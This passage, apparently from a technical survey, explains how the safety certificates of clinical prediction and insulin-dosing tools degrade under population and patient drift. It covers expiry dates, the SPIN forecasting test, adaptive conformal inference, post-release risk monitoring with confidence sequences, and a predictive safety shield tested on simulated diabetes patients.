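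A small hospital with 165 sepsis cases a year needs more than seven months to collect 99. By then the average test case is 3.6 months old, and the population may have moved 1.8 points away from the one that produced the data. The remaining 0.2 points would last about 12 days. Such a hospital has to pool data, accept a higher limit or justify assuming a slower rate of change.

### Why the distance is hard to estimate

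The rate of 0.5 points a month is an assumption, and the hospital can't easily replace it with a measurement. The distance includes outcomes, which take time to arrive. Even for inputs alone, comparing two samples directly fails when there are many inputs. Twenty yes-or-no inputs can form more than a million patient profiles. If all the profiles were about equally common, two samples of 1,000 patients from the same population would have almost no profiles in common, so they would appear nearly 100 points apart although the true distance is zero.

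Simplifying the data makes the comparison possible but can hide part of the change. The software from Fernández-Narro and colleagues, for example, compresses many features into at most three dimensions for plotting. A classifier trained to tell old patients from new ones can also miss part of the change. If it is right 55% of the time on equal numbers of both, the distance is at least 10 points, but a better classifier might reveal a larger one. Setting an expiry date requires a maximum distance, but both methods estimate only a minimum.

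Random variation is also large compared with the changes that matter. If half of a small hospital's 417 monthly patients have a given feature, the difference in that proportion between two months has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, seven times the assumed monthly growth. No measurement of past change can show how far the population will move next month.

### How clinical tools age

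The hospital's own past is still the best available guide to a plausible rate of change. Fernández-Narro and colleagues' software can train a model on each period of a hospital's records and test it on every other period. With five years of data, this gives a five-by-five grid showing how quickly performance falls as the gap between training and testing grows. The software trains its own models, so the grid shows how fast the hospital's data go out of date for models of that kind. It doesn't test the sepsis alert the hospital uses. To test that, the hospital would have to keep the alert's old versions and scores.

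Some changes, however, do not happen at a steady monthly rate. Fernández-Narro and colleagues name the Covid-19 pandemic as a cause of abrupt shift and changing clinical guidelines as a cause of more gradual shift. University of Michigan Hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert in April 2020, after the pandemic had changed its patient population and the alert was producing many spurious warnings. If the hospital had issued a safety certificate in December 2019 that was valid for four months, the certificate would have offered little protection.

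Definitions and codes can change just as suddenly. In 2016, an international task force redefined sepsis to require organ damage. The older definition included infected patients with signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse, so a miss rate measured under it describes a broader and generally less sick group. In October 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. The switch changed every input code for models that use diagnosis codes as inputs, and it changed the outcome labels for models scored against those codes.

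Outside medicine, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to predict income from 2014 US census data and applied them to 2018 data from the same states. Their results show that a model can become less accurate and less fair across groups in four years, without any single event like a pandemic. A hospital can't use these results to estimate how fast its own model will get worse, because incomes and infections change for different reasons.

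A certificate for a clinical tool therefore needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it early, such as a new guideline, a new definition of the outcome, a change of codes or the opening of a new department. After such an event, the developer should test the tool only on cases from the new period, as Rhee did by limiting the stroke study to patients treated after the 2018 change in guidelines. This avoids mixing old and new practice, but the hospital has the least usable data right after the change, when it most needs a new test.

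## When one patient's response to treatment changes slowly

An insulin calculator can become unsafe even if only one person uses it, because her insulin sensitivity can change. Insulin sensitivity is how far a given amount of insulin lowers a person's glucose. In an earlier example, a patient with a glucose of 180 mg/dL took 10.8 units for a 60-gram meal, with a target of 120. If her sensitivity rises by 25% and her settings stay the same, that dose leaves her at about 86 instead. If it rises by 42%, she ends at about 63, which is hypoglycemia. If her sensitivity falls, the dose is too small and her glucose stays high.

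### How fast insulin needs change

A person's insulin needs vary a lot from day to day. *Coming of age*, a review of automated insulin delivery, puts the average variation at about 20% during waking hours and 30% overnight. Needs can range from a third to three times the planned amount even without illness. Hegab (2022), in *Diurnal Variation of Real-Life Insulin Sensitivity Factor Among Children and Adolescents*, followed 93 young patients, who needed more insulin to correct high glucose in the morning than later in the day.

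Exercise can have a delayed effect. *The Acute and Residual Effect of a Single Exercise Session* cites studies in which one session raised insulin sensitivity for 12 to 48 hours, and others that found no such effect. According to *Diabetes Mellitus and Long-Distance Running*, low glucose can occur 6 to 28 hours after vigorous exercise.

Other changes build up over weeks or months. *Physical Exercise as a Therapeutic Approach* describes a study in which eight weeks of interval training raised the body's uptake of glucose in response to insulin by 42% in people with type 2 diabetes. *The historical context and scientific legacy of John O. Holloszy* reports that trained people can also lose insulin sensitivity quickly, with a significant drop after ten days without exercise. *Insulin Resistance in Type 1 Diabetes* (Apostolopoulou, Lambadiari and colleagues, 2025) associates low insulin sensitivity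 with obesity, puberty and infections.

The evidence on the menstrual cycle is weaker. Gamarra and Trimboli (2023), in *Menstrual Cycle, Glucose Control and Insulin Sensitivity in Type 1 Diabetes*, found 14 studies with 4 to 124 patients each, but could not combine their results. *Type 1 Diabetes and the Menstrual Cycle* notes that many studies found changes in only some of the women, so a calculator would have to learn any monthly pattern from the patient's own records.

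Insulin needs change much more in the years after diagnosis. In *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements*, Royston, Ware and colleagues (2025) analysed 48 patients aged 10 to 16 whose pumps adjusted their insulin automatically. The average daily dose rose from 27 units in the first three months to 54 a year later and 66 after almost four years. Lower sensitivity can explain only part of this rise, because patients also gradually stop producing their own insulin. Some of the rise may also reflect growth, which the study couldn't separate out because its weight records were incomplete.

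Even a change this large is hard to see against the daily variation. Doubling in a year means a rise of about 0.19% a day, while a patient's dose varied by about 23% from day to day. If the daily variation was independent, a child who followed the average would need about 90 days of records before a fitted trend was two standard errors from zero. By then, the dose she needed would have risen by about 18%.

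Severe illness can change insulin needs much faster. *Muscle weakness after critical illness* cites reductions in insulin sensitivity of up to 70% in intensive-care patients. *Reducing the impact of insulin sensitivity variability on glycaemic outcomes* reports that its patients' median sensitivity rose by 42% between the first and second six-hour periods of intensive care, and by another 28% in the third. Recovery can also be slow. *Glycemic dysregulation and insulin resistance across acute and post-acute COVID-19* describes adults who were still less sensitive to insulin six months after infection, though a study of mostly mild cases found no significant change.

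### What past data can show about a future day

A certificate for new settings has to apply to the days when the patient will use them. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, state this as

Pr( score of the new settings on day k + h ≥ score of the old settings on day k + h ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k is the last recorded day, h is the number of days ahead, and δ is again the failure probability. If the patient's body could change in any way overnight, we could learn nothing about this future day from her past scores. The only way to guarantee the inequality would then be to keep the old settings.

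One possible assumption is that the body changes only slightly from one day to the next. Chandak and colleagues show that the score of any fixed treatment rule then changes per day by at most

L = γR / (1 − γ)² × p + r / (1 − γ)

This is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. The score is the sum of the rewards at each step of the day, with a discount γ that makes each reward count for slightly less than the one before. R is the largest possible reward. From one day to the next, the probabilities of the patient's next state can change by at most p in total, and an average reward can change by at most r.

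With γ = 0.99, R = 1, p = 0.001 and r = 0, the score can move by up to 9.9 points a day. The scale runs from −100 to +100, so after 21 days the bound no longer rules out any score.

The bound is large because small changes in probability add up over many steps. Suppose a patient always stays well and earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a score of 100. Then her body changes so that at each step she has a 0.05% chance of moving permanently to a state with a reward of −1. One probability falls by 0.0005 and another rises by 0.0005, so p is 0.001, and her score drops to 90.6. This drop of 9.4 points is almost as large as the bound, so no proof could tighten the bound much without further assumptions.

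### How SPIN forecasts performance

In their method, SPIN, Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that the score of each treatment rule follows a smooth curve over time, with independent random variation around it each day. The usual assumption of no change corresponds to a horizontal line. The method has five steps.

1. Split the recorded days into one part for choosing new settings and another for testing them.
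2. Use importance weights to estimate how the new settings would have scored on each past day.
3. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to the coming days.
4. Calculate an interval around the forecast.
5. Do the same for the old settings, and replace them only if the lower bound for the new settings is above the upper bound for the old.

Each of the two bounds gets half of δ. If the new settings don't pass, the patient keeps the old ones while the program collects more data.

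The interval in the fourth step is difficult to calculate because each patient has only one history. SPIN uses the wild bootstrap, which creates artificial histories from the real one. For each day, it takes the gap between the estimated score and the fitted curve and reverses the gap's sign with probability one half. It then adds the gaps back to the curve, fits a new curve and makes a new forecast. In the experiments, the safety test repeated this 500 times, and the spread of the forecasts determined the interval. Each gap stays with its own day, so days with noisy estimates remain noisy in the artificial histories.

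A forecast can lead to the opposite choice from a test based on past averages. Suppose new settings start out 10 points better than the old ones, but their advantage shrinks by 0.2 points a day. Their average advantage over 60 days is about 4 points, so a test of the average would favour them. But they have been worse than the old settings since day 50, and a week after the test they would be more than 3 points worse.

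### The diabetes and recommender experiments

Chandak and colleagues first tested SPIN on simulated diabetes, using the same open-source simulator as the Seldonian Toolkit. They moved the patient's insulin sensitivity and other body parameters back and forth between two known configurations. The old values of CR and CF were close to the best for the first day. The comparison method also had a safety test, but it assumed that nothing changed.

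The comparison method was safe without drift, but with drift it chose settings worse than the old ones far more often than the 5% target allowed, while SPIN stayed near the target. Chandak and colleagues plot these results but give no exact rates. The two methods improved treatment by similar amounts on average, because the comparison method sometimes found better settings than SPIN but also chose harmful ones that offset the gain.

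The simulated patient did not exactly follow the smooth curves that SPIN assumes, which makes the result more encouraging. However, "safe" here refers to a combined score for high and low glucose, not to the number of lows.

Exact failure rates are available for a second simulation, in which a program recommends products to a user whose interests change with the seasons. The table shows how often each method chose a rule that was worse than the old one. The target failure rate was again 5%.

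| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

SPIN did much better than the alternatives under drift but still exceeded the target at the two higher speeds. Each of its rates is an average over 10,000 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess. Some excess is unsurprising because the method reuses test data in later tests and its curves did not always fit the true trend. Without drift, SPIN improved on the old rule by less than the test that assumes no change, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.85.

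### Why slow drift was more dangerous

The test that assumed no change failed most often when drift was slow. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the width of its intervals. Fast drift makes past scores vary more, which widens the interval, so the test usually keeps the old rule. Slow drift adds little variation, so the interval stays narrow and the test approves a new rule even though its advantage is disappearing.

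In the earlier example, with 60 days of data and a standard deviation of 6 points, the margin of a t-test at 95% confidence is 1.3 points, so new settings with an average advantage of 4 points pass. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin is 4.3 points and the same settings fail. The test does not account for the trend in either case, but the wider margin happens to protect the patient.

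A developer therefore can't dismiss drift just because it is slow. Daily variation hid the changes in insulin dose after diagnosis for about three months, but within a year the changes were large enough to make a dose wrong.

### Where SPIN's assumptions fail

SPIN can't handle jumps. If an infection suddenly halves a patient's insulin sensitivity, a curve fitted to the previous weeks will give the wrong forecast. The curves also have a fixed number of parameters, so a trend has to keep the same pattern, such as a regular cycle, for as long as the records continue. The insulin doses in Royston and colleagues' study instead rose steeply in the first year and more slowly afterwards. Chandak and colleagues suggest testing how well the curve fits before using SPIN, but a good fit to past data doesn't rule out a later jump.

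The daily variation must also be independent. Neighbouring days tend to resemble each other, so SPIN's intervals would usually be too narrow.

Another assumption is that past treatment doesn't influence the drift. This is doubtful for insulin. Apostolopoulou and colleagues write that insulin treatment may itself make people with type 1 diabetes more resistant to it. If so, new settings that give larger doses could change the patient's future response in a way that her records under the old settings don't show.

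Even if all the assumptions hold, the proof shows only that the confidence level approaches 95% as the number of recorded days grows without limit. It doesn't establish how many days are enough, so SPIN's certificate is approximate, like those based on Student's t. A real patient may also change in new ways while she collects more data.

Another problem with the relative constraint is that it counts a refusal as safe, as the original Seldonian test does, although the old treatment can become dangerous as the patient changes. If her insulin sensitivity rises by 42%, a refusal leaves her on settings that take her glucose to 63 mg/dL after the example meal. To prevent this, the developer needs a fixed limit on low glucose and has to forecast whether the old settings still meet it.

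### Later forecasting methods

SPIN's forecasting step comes from Prognosticator, an algorithm that Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues introduced in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020). Prognosticator searches for the rule with the best predicted future score and has no safety test. Later work has mostly improved the forecasts.

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, introduced OPEN, a method that allows for past actions affecting the drift. Their example is a robot that earns 8 points a day for walking and 10 for running. Running wears out its motors and reduces all future rewards. A method that attributes the wear to outside causes will select running every day, because running always earns more that day, and the wear will get worse.

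OPEN assumes that the way performance changes is fixed. It learns how one day's score depends on the previous day's score and the rule in use, then applies this relation repeatedly to forecast future scores. It needs importance weights twice, once to estimate how the new rule would have scored and once to estimate how the patient would have changed under that rule.

Noise in the estimated scores makes the effect of one day's score on the next look weaker than it is. If half of their variation is noise, ordinary regression finds only half the true effect. OPEN corrects for this by using earlier scores to filter out the noise. In a diabetes simulation with drift that didn't depend on treatment, OPEN's forecasts were more accurate than those of a version of Prognosticator. But OPEN gives an estimate without a confidence bound, so it can't replace SPIN's safety test.

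*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) also estimates the value of a rule at a future time, using patterns in the data over time. Its motivating example is an online shopping company that wants to predict next month's results from last month's records. The estimate has low bias only under certain conditions, and a developer would have to check whether a patient's records meet them.

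### Adaptive conformal inference

A different approach makes no assumption about how the patient changes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) adjusts prediction sets after each outcome. Suppose a program gives a range for a patient's lowest glucose each night and should be wrong on 5% of nights. It keeps a working error rate, which starts at 5% and determines the width of the range, and updates it every morning:

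new rate = old rate + step × (5% − error)

The error is 1 if the true value was outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a step of 0.01, a correct range raises the working rate by 0.05 percentage points, which makes the next range slightly narrower. An error lowers it by 0.95 points, which makes the next range wider. If the working rate falls below zero, the range includes every possible value, so the program can't make another error until the rate rises above zero.

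This limits the total number of errors. Each error beyond the 5% target lowers the working rate by a net 1 point. The rate starts at 5% and can't fall below −1%, so the program can make at most six excess errors. Over a year, it can be wrong on at most 24 nights, or 6.6%, however the patient's body changes.

But the errors can all come at once. If the program makes no errors for a year, the working rate climbs to about 23% and the ranges become too narrow to cover a sudden change. The program could then be wrong on 25 nights in a row before the range widened to include every value. Its error rate over the 390 nights would be 6.4%, which is within the guarantee, even though every error came when the patient most needed accurate predictions.

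An error here also means a wrong prediction, not harm to the patient. An overnight glucose of 55 mg/dL is not an error if the predicted range included 55. To prevent harm, the calculator would have to reduce the dose whenever the range extended below 70 mg/dL, and the guarantee doesn't cover how well that would work.

Later versions are designed to react faster to change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a method that also keeps the error rate close to the target over shorter periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that adapts faster but still guarantees only the long-run average. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes a method whose error rate at a given moment also approaches the target. That result needs further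 assumptions, including a linear model of how the prediction errors depend on the inputs. A developer would have to justify these assumptions for the patient in question.

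## Monitoring after release and blocking dangerous advice

Expiry dates and drift forecasts depend on assumptions about how fast patients change. A hospital that keeps recording outcomes after release can check those assumptions and withdraw a tool whose violation rate has risen. It can also add a shield, which checks recommendations at the time of use and blocks or discourages those predicted to be dangerous.

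### Why weekly checks cause false alarms

Suppose a hospital tests each week's septic patients separately, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that the alert's miss rate has risen. If the miss rate stays the same for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Recalculating a single 95% bound each week from all the data so far causes fewer false alarms, because consecutive bounds share most of their patients, but the chance of at least one still approaches 100% as the hospital keeps checking. An ordinary bound has its stated error rate only if the hospital decides in advance when to calculate it.

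Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated sequences of yes-or-no outcomes with a constant true rate of 60%. They recalculated a lower bound on that rate, with a nominal error rate of 10%, as the data came in. The share of sequences in which the bound had ever been above the true rate soon exceeded 10% for an ordinary bound but stayed within 10% for a confidence sequence.

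A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one after each new case, that are all correct together with the stated probability. One way to build it uses an e-process, which works like a betting game. The hospital starts with 1 unit of play money and bets that the miss rate is above 3%. After each septic patient, it multiplies its money by

0.08 / 0.03 = 2.67 if the alert missed the patient

0.92 / 0.97 = 0.948 if the alert caught the patient

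If the true miss rate is 3%, the average multiplier is 0.03 × 2.67 + 0.97 × 0.948 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the hospital loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, a player in such a game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The hospital can therefore check its balance after every patient and raise an alarm at 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long it continues.

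The 8% in these multipliers is the hospital's guess at the new miss rate. A poor guess above 3% delays the alarm but doesn't make false alarms more frequent. To turn the game into a confidence sequence, the hospital plays a separate game against every possible miss rate and keeps the rates against which it has never reached 20 units.

### The alarm rule

Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when

lower bound on current risk > upper bound on original risk + tolerance

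The original risk is estimated on a test set of fixed size, so an ordinary bound is enough, while the bound on the current risk comes from a confidence sequence. Each bound usually gets half of δ, the allowed chance of a false alarm. If the average risk since release never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. The cases must be independent and their scores must have a known range, but the population can change in any way. A hospital can also compare the bound on the current risk with a fixed limit, such as a 5% miss rate, instead of the original risk plus the tolerance.

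This rule does not raise an alarm for harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones. Only one distortion, arguably the one that looked least harmful to a person, consistently raised the error rate enough for an alarm. In another, they monitored prediction sets built with Bates and colleagues' method while adding fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A monitor that compared only the inputs could have raised an alarm for the harmless distortions too.

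A tool can be unsafe even if no alarm has gone off. A release test approves a tool only if the upper bound is within the limit, while the alarm goes off only if the lower bound is above that limit. An alert that misses 6% of septic patients could run for years without triggering an alarm set at 5%.

### How long an alarm takes

If the miss rate rises from 3% to 8%, the logarithm of the hospital's money grows by an average of

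0.08 × ln(0.08/0.03) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.97) = 0.030

per patient. Reaching 20 units takes ln(20)/0.030, or about 100 patients. Other tests with the same false-alarm limit can't do much better, because this one already uses the correct old and new rates. At ten septic patients a week, with outcomes known after 30 days, the alarm comes after about 14 weeks. By then, the alert has missed about seven more patients than it would have at the old rate. The small hospital with 165 sepsis cases a year would wait more than eight months.

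These figures assume that the hospital knows the original rate exactly and wants to detect any increase. The table shows how the delay grows when the hospital instead needs evidence that the rate is above a higher threshold. The true rate is 8% in every row.

| Threshold for the alarm | Labelled cases needed | Weeks until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, the known original rate | about 100 | 14 |
| 5%, the violation limit | about 370 | 41 |
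| 6.2%, the upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance | about 1,440 | 148 |

The last row assumes a tolerance of 1 percentage point and a release test with 8 misses among 300 patients. Using half of a 5% δ, that test gives an upper bound of 5.2% on the miss rate. Much of the delay comes from the small release test. With ten times as many patients and the same miss rate, the alarm would need fewer than 300 cases.

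A long safe period before the change adds to the delay. After 200 patients at a 3% miss rate, the hospital typically has about 0.01 units left in the betting game, and it needs about 150 extra cases at the new rate to get back to 1. The average risk since release also changes slowly. If the miss rate rises to 8% after 500 patients at 3%, the average does not pass 5% until another 333 patients have arrived.

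The hospital can instead start a new test with every patient and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This detects late changes faster, but the total chance of a false alarm is no longer limited. Podkopaev and Ramdas guarantee only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases, which is 20 cases when δ is 5%. To guarantee an average of 1,000 cases, or about two years at ten a week, the hospital needs a δ of 0.1% for each test. Detecting the rise from 3% to 8% then takes about 230 cases instead of 100.

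### Late, missing and altered outcomes

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its known outcome the blind period, and notes that it can last months or years in medicine. Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule accepts delayed results, but the order they arrive in can bias it. If reviewing a chart takes a week when the alert fired and a month when it didn't, the first results will include too few misses. The hospital should therefore group patients by admission date and wait for all of a group's results before applying the rule to it.

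A hospital never learns some patients' outcomes, for example when a septic patient transfers to another hospital. As the share of unknown outcomes rises, the recorded miss rate can differ more from the true one, so the hospital should monitor that share along with the miss rate.

A successful alert can also prevent the event it predicted. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without treatment, and the alert warns about 95 of them. Doctors treat them early, and 40 never meet the definition of sepsis. The records then contain 60 septic patients, including the 5 that the alert missed, so the miss rate appears to be 8.3% instead of 5%. The 40 prevented cases look like false alarms, and retraining the alert on these records would lead it to classify similar patients as low risk.

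Alerts can also make the recorded miss rate too low by adding milder cases to the count of septic patients, as may have happened with COMPOSER. If there are 40 such cases and the alert flagged them all, the recorded miss rate falls from 5 in 100 to 5 in 140, or 3.6%.

The hospital can reduce both problems by also counting misses per 1,000 admissions, since preventing sepsis in flagged patients doesn't change the number of misses. But that figure rises when sepsis becomes more common, so it can't replace the miss rate. Hiding the alert for a random sample of patients would show what happens without it, but this is hard to justify once good evidence shows that the alert saves lives. Reviewers can instead examine the charts of flagged patients who were treated early and judge whether sepsis was developing, but the miss rate then depends on their judgment.

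### Monitoring with few outcomes

Hospitals have many more patient records than reviewed charts. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use both. A second model predicts the missing outcomes, and the reviewed cases correct its errors:

estimated risk = η × predicted risk in unreviewed cases + true risk in reviewed cases − η × predicted risk in reviewed cases

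The number η controls how much the estimate relies on predictions. Suppose η is 1 and the second model estimates that a tool was wrong for 7% of unreviewed patients. It estimates 6% for the reviewed patients, but clinicians find 9%. The corrected estimate is 7% + (9% − 6%) = 10%.

The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, and a confidence sequence built from it still limits false alarms. The method requires reviewed and unreviewed cases to come from the same population in each period, so the hospital has to choose charts for review at random. Charts reviewed because of a complaint don't qualify. The method also needs reviewed cases from every period, so it doesn't remove the 30-day wait.

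In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an image task, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, and monitoring with labelled cases alone did so at about step 800. In a task where a language model answered questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Using the unlabelled cases shortened the delay by about 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. These experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a hospital that wanted a 5% chance would have to wait longer for an alarm.

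The gain is modest partly because the correction widens the range of possible estimates. A reviewed case's score lies between 0 and 1, but with η at 1 the combined estimate can range from −1 to 2, which makes the confidence sequence wider. The predictions have to reduce random variation enough to offset this. In the language-model task, better predictions led to earlier alarms, with the average at step 509 for the weakest of five second models and step 450 for the strongest.

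### Monitoring without outcomes

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, monitor a tool after release without using outcomes from that period. They train a second model on old data to predict the size of the tool's error in each case, then choose a cutoff that separates large errors from small ones. After release, they track the share of cases whose predicted error is above the cutoff and raise an alarm when that share has risen enough.

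The second model only needs to rank most cases correctly. On four public datasets, including one health survey, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. With a suitable cutoff, it still found 40% to 90% of the large errors after the data changed. Usually, less than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false positives, though the share sometimes reached 40%.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of all cases that are wrongly flagged does not rise after release. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold exactly, but found only small violations in realistic tests. A hospital could break the assumption by opening a cancer centre. The second model might flag many of the new patients because they are unusual, even though the sepsis alert worked well for them.

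Even if the assumption holds, the monitor can't detect a concept shift that leaves the recorded inputs unchanged. In Solozobov's experiments on payment fraud, monitors that used no outcomes detected every simulated change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the relation between inputs and outcomes. A related label-free method also raised no alarm in Zhang and colleagues' image task. Label-free monitoring is therefore useful as an early warning between chart reviews, but can't replace them.

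### Approving updates again and again

Monitoring often leads to an update, and each updated tool needs its own safety test. Suppose a developer submits a new version every month, all the versions are slightly above the violation limit, and each test uses fresh data with δ at 5%. The chance of at least one wrong approval in a year is up to

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

If the tests share data, the total error probability could be as high as 60%. To keep it at 5%, the developer has to divide δ among the tests. Equal shares work for a fixed number of tests. For an unlimited number, Podkopaev and Ramdas give two series that add up to δ. One halves the share each time (δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on), and the other gives test number i a share of 6δ/(π²i²).

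| Division of a total δ of 5% | Share for test 1 | Share for test 12 | Clean cases for test 12, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve equal shares | 0.42% | 0.42% | 107 |
| Halving each time | 2.5% | 0.0012% | 221 |
| Dividing by the square of the test number | 3.0% | 0.021% | 165 |

If δ were not divided among the tests, each test would need at least 59 clean cases. Equal shares require the fewest clean cases by the twelfth test, but they leave no δ for a thirteenth. Testing fewer updates would also reduce the number of cases needed per test. A developer who tests four versions a year can give each a δ of 1.25%, which requires 86 clean cases.

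Limits on individual updates are common in work on adapting models. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose among fixed options. Their method deploys an update only if a test on new data indicates an improvement and accuracy on older data falls by no more than 5 points. The chance of accepting a version that doesn't help is at most 10% per candidate, but each update can produce two candidates, so the chance could reach 20% per update. The method also certifies a new abstention threshold for each new type of data. This certificate limits errors among the answers the model gives, but passing the improvement test doesn't show that an update is safe.

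### The diabetes testbed

Monitoring detects harm only after it has happened. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Minjae Kwon, Josephine Lamp and Lu Feng, ICML 2026) tests a way to prevent some of it. Lamp works at Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors. The study simulates 30 virtual patients, ten in each of three age groups, and three treatment situations: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Combining the age groups and treatment situations with eight learning algorithms gives 72 settings.

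All eight algorithms try to limit harm during training by keeping an average penalty below a set level. Each learned from one-day simulations of only one virtual patient per age group and treatment situation. The researchers then tested the learned rules on the nine other patients in each group for seven days, without retraining. The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The table also shows how much the shield changed time in range.

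| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Change with shield, type 1 | Change with shield, type 2 with pump | Change with shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
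| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Kwon, Lamp and Feng give two example targets: more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. The risk index penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients but neither on the new ones. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or about two to three hours a day. The eighth, PCPO, controlled glucose badly from the start.

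This shows that meeting a constraint in training is not evidence of safety for other patients. It doesn't show that a certificate from a held-out test would fail, because these algorithms had no such certificate. One patient per group would also have been too few to support a useful one. The longer test may also have contributed to the drop, since small errors can build up over a week.

### How the shield works

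The shield checks the learned rule's recommendations every five minutes. When glucose is at least 80 mg/dL, it follows these steps:

1. Take the insulin doses that the learned rule is most likely to recommend, and combine each with every available meal size.
2. Forecast the patient's glucose over a limited period ahead for each combination.
3. Penalise combinations whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, which is stricter than the clinical limit of 180.
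4. Recalculate the probability of each recommendation with these penalties. If no forecast shows a problem, leave the recommendation unchanged.

The forecasting model learns several basic glucose curves from simulated data and adapts to each patient by combining the curves according to that patient's recent records. Its average error for forecasts of up to two hours was 2.8 mg/dL, compared with 3.2 and 4.1 for two simpler models.

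Below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrate, for example 15 grams, without relying on forecasts. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it does neither and leaves the decision to the learned rule. Kwon, Lamp and Feng turned off prediction in this range because small errors made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending carbohydrate.

This gap includes readings from 60 to 70, which count as hypoglycemia. The simulator has a rule that refuses insulin when the sensor reads below 70, so the patients had some protection there. From 70 to 80, neither the shield nor that rule would stop a dose, even if glucose was falling. A real calculator would need the simulator's rule built in, and probably a check for falling glucose.

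### What the shield improved

The headline gains of 13.5 and 14.2 points come from two of the stronger algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, in type 2 patients with pumps. The same algorithms gained only 4.7 and 8.1 points in type 1 patients. Kwon, Lamp and Feng report an average gain of 6.1 points for type 1, which appears to leave out the two algorithms that did slightly worse with the shield. The average for all eight algorithms is 4.5 points. In type 2 patients without pumps, the shield made glucose more variable with three of the algorithms.

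Even with the shield, 10 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and treatment situation missed at least one of the two targets. The shield can only change the probabilities of options that the learned rule already considers, so it did little for PCPO. A simpler shield with fixed thresholds sometimes worked better for very poor rules, but with most others it did worse than the predictive shield, and often worse than no shield. Large insulin corrections drove glucose too low, the shield responded with food, and glucose rose again.

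These results probably overstate the benefit for real patients, because the forecasting model was trained and tested on the same simulator. Kwon, Lamp and Feng warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. Time in range also doesn't distinguish high readings from low ones, so a developer who wants to certify a limit on hypoglycemia has to count low readings separately.

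### What the shield can guarantee

Kwon, Lamp and Feng prove a conditional safety guarantee, but the shield as tested has no unconditional one. Suppose that, for any recommendation, the probability that the glucose forecast is ever more than 10 mg/dL too high is at most α. If the shield permits only recommendations whose forecast stays at or above 80 mg/dL, glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL throughout the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α.

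To use this result, a developer would need to know α for new patients, which can't be determined from the average forecast error. Forecasts could be accurate overall but often too high for a patient who has just exercised. A developer could estimate α from held-out patients, but drift could make that estimate inaccurate.

Choosing among forecasts also weakens the guarantee. If the shield compares 20 combinations and α is 1% for each, the chance that at least one forecast is too high by more than 10 mg/dL could reach 20%. Because the shield selects for safe forecasts, it is more likely to permit combinations whose forecasts are too high. This is the same problem as choosing a tool and testing it on the same data.

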